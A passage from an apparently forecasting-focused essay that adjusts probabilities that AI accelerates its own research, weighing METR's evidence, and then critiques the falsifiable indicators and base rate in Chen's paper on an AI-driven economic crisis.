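| OpenAI has paused training, and several industry leaders favour slower development | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |

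The combined multiplier is about 2.2, which raises the probability to 36%.

METR's study gets the largest multiplier because METR saw data that nobody else outside the company has seen. The study could still be a poor guide to the whole frontier. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. A reader who trusts the redacted evidence less could cut the multiplier from 3 to 1.5, which gives 22%. A multiplier of 5 gives 48%.

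The staff's estimates add little because they come from the same company and, according to Infobae, METR noted that people had put little effort into their answers. The findings of Kinniment and colleagues on public models are somewhat more independent, but they come from METR too. If we gave each of these three rows a multiplier of 3, the probability would be 76%.

The index would also miss faster progress if laboratories didn't release their best models. A rise of less than 21 points would therefore be weak evidence that research hadn't accelerated.

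The chance of both events is probably lower than the 15% we'd get by multiplying 43% by 36%, because faster progress would attract money for more chips, and a shortage of chips would hold back experiments.

### A published list of indicators

Few published lists of AI indicators include the results that would prove them wrong. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) is an exception. It examines how successful AI could cause an economic crisis. In the model, AI replaces well-paid office workers, who then spend less. Companies lose sales and respond by replacing more workers. Chen calls the paper a stress test, not a forecast.

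The paper makes eleven predictions, each with an indicator, a data source and a condition under which it fails. One is that office workers in occupations exposed to AI will see higher unemployment or stagnant wages. It fails if, through 2028, those occupations have faster wage growth or lower unemployment than others. Such a prediction is much better than a warning like Handy's, which has no deadline.

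Some conditions are less clear. The prediction about rapid AI progress fails if benchmark scores level off or if surveys show that fewer than 20% of companies have deployed AI through 2028. The Census Bureau's broader question already gives 22%, and McKinsey found that 40% of large companies were scaling up agents. Surveys with narrower definitions could give much lower figures, so the paper would need to name one survey and one question.

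The list also lacks hit and false-alarm rates, and Chen's data suggest that false alarms could be a problem. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, as the theory predicts. But they had also grown more slowly in those occupations between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI could have been the cause, so a forecaster watching this indicator in 2019 would have recorded a false alarm. After Chen subtracts the earlier trend, the remaining effect is less than half as large and isn't statistically significant.

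Several of the predictions are also causally linked. If well-paid workers lost income, they would spend less and some would fall behind on their mortgages, but the list counts pay, spending and mortgage arrears separately. Three confirmed predictions could then be evidence of a single fall in income, whatever its cause.

Chen gives one number that resembles a base rate. In 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs, about 14% produced a crisis, meaning a shortfall in demand of more than 30%. This share equals the probability of a real crisis only if the model is right and the random inputs match what we believe about the economy. A forecaster could start from 14% anyway, but should treat it as a judgement, like the 30% and 20% above.
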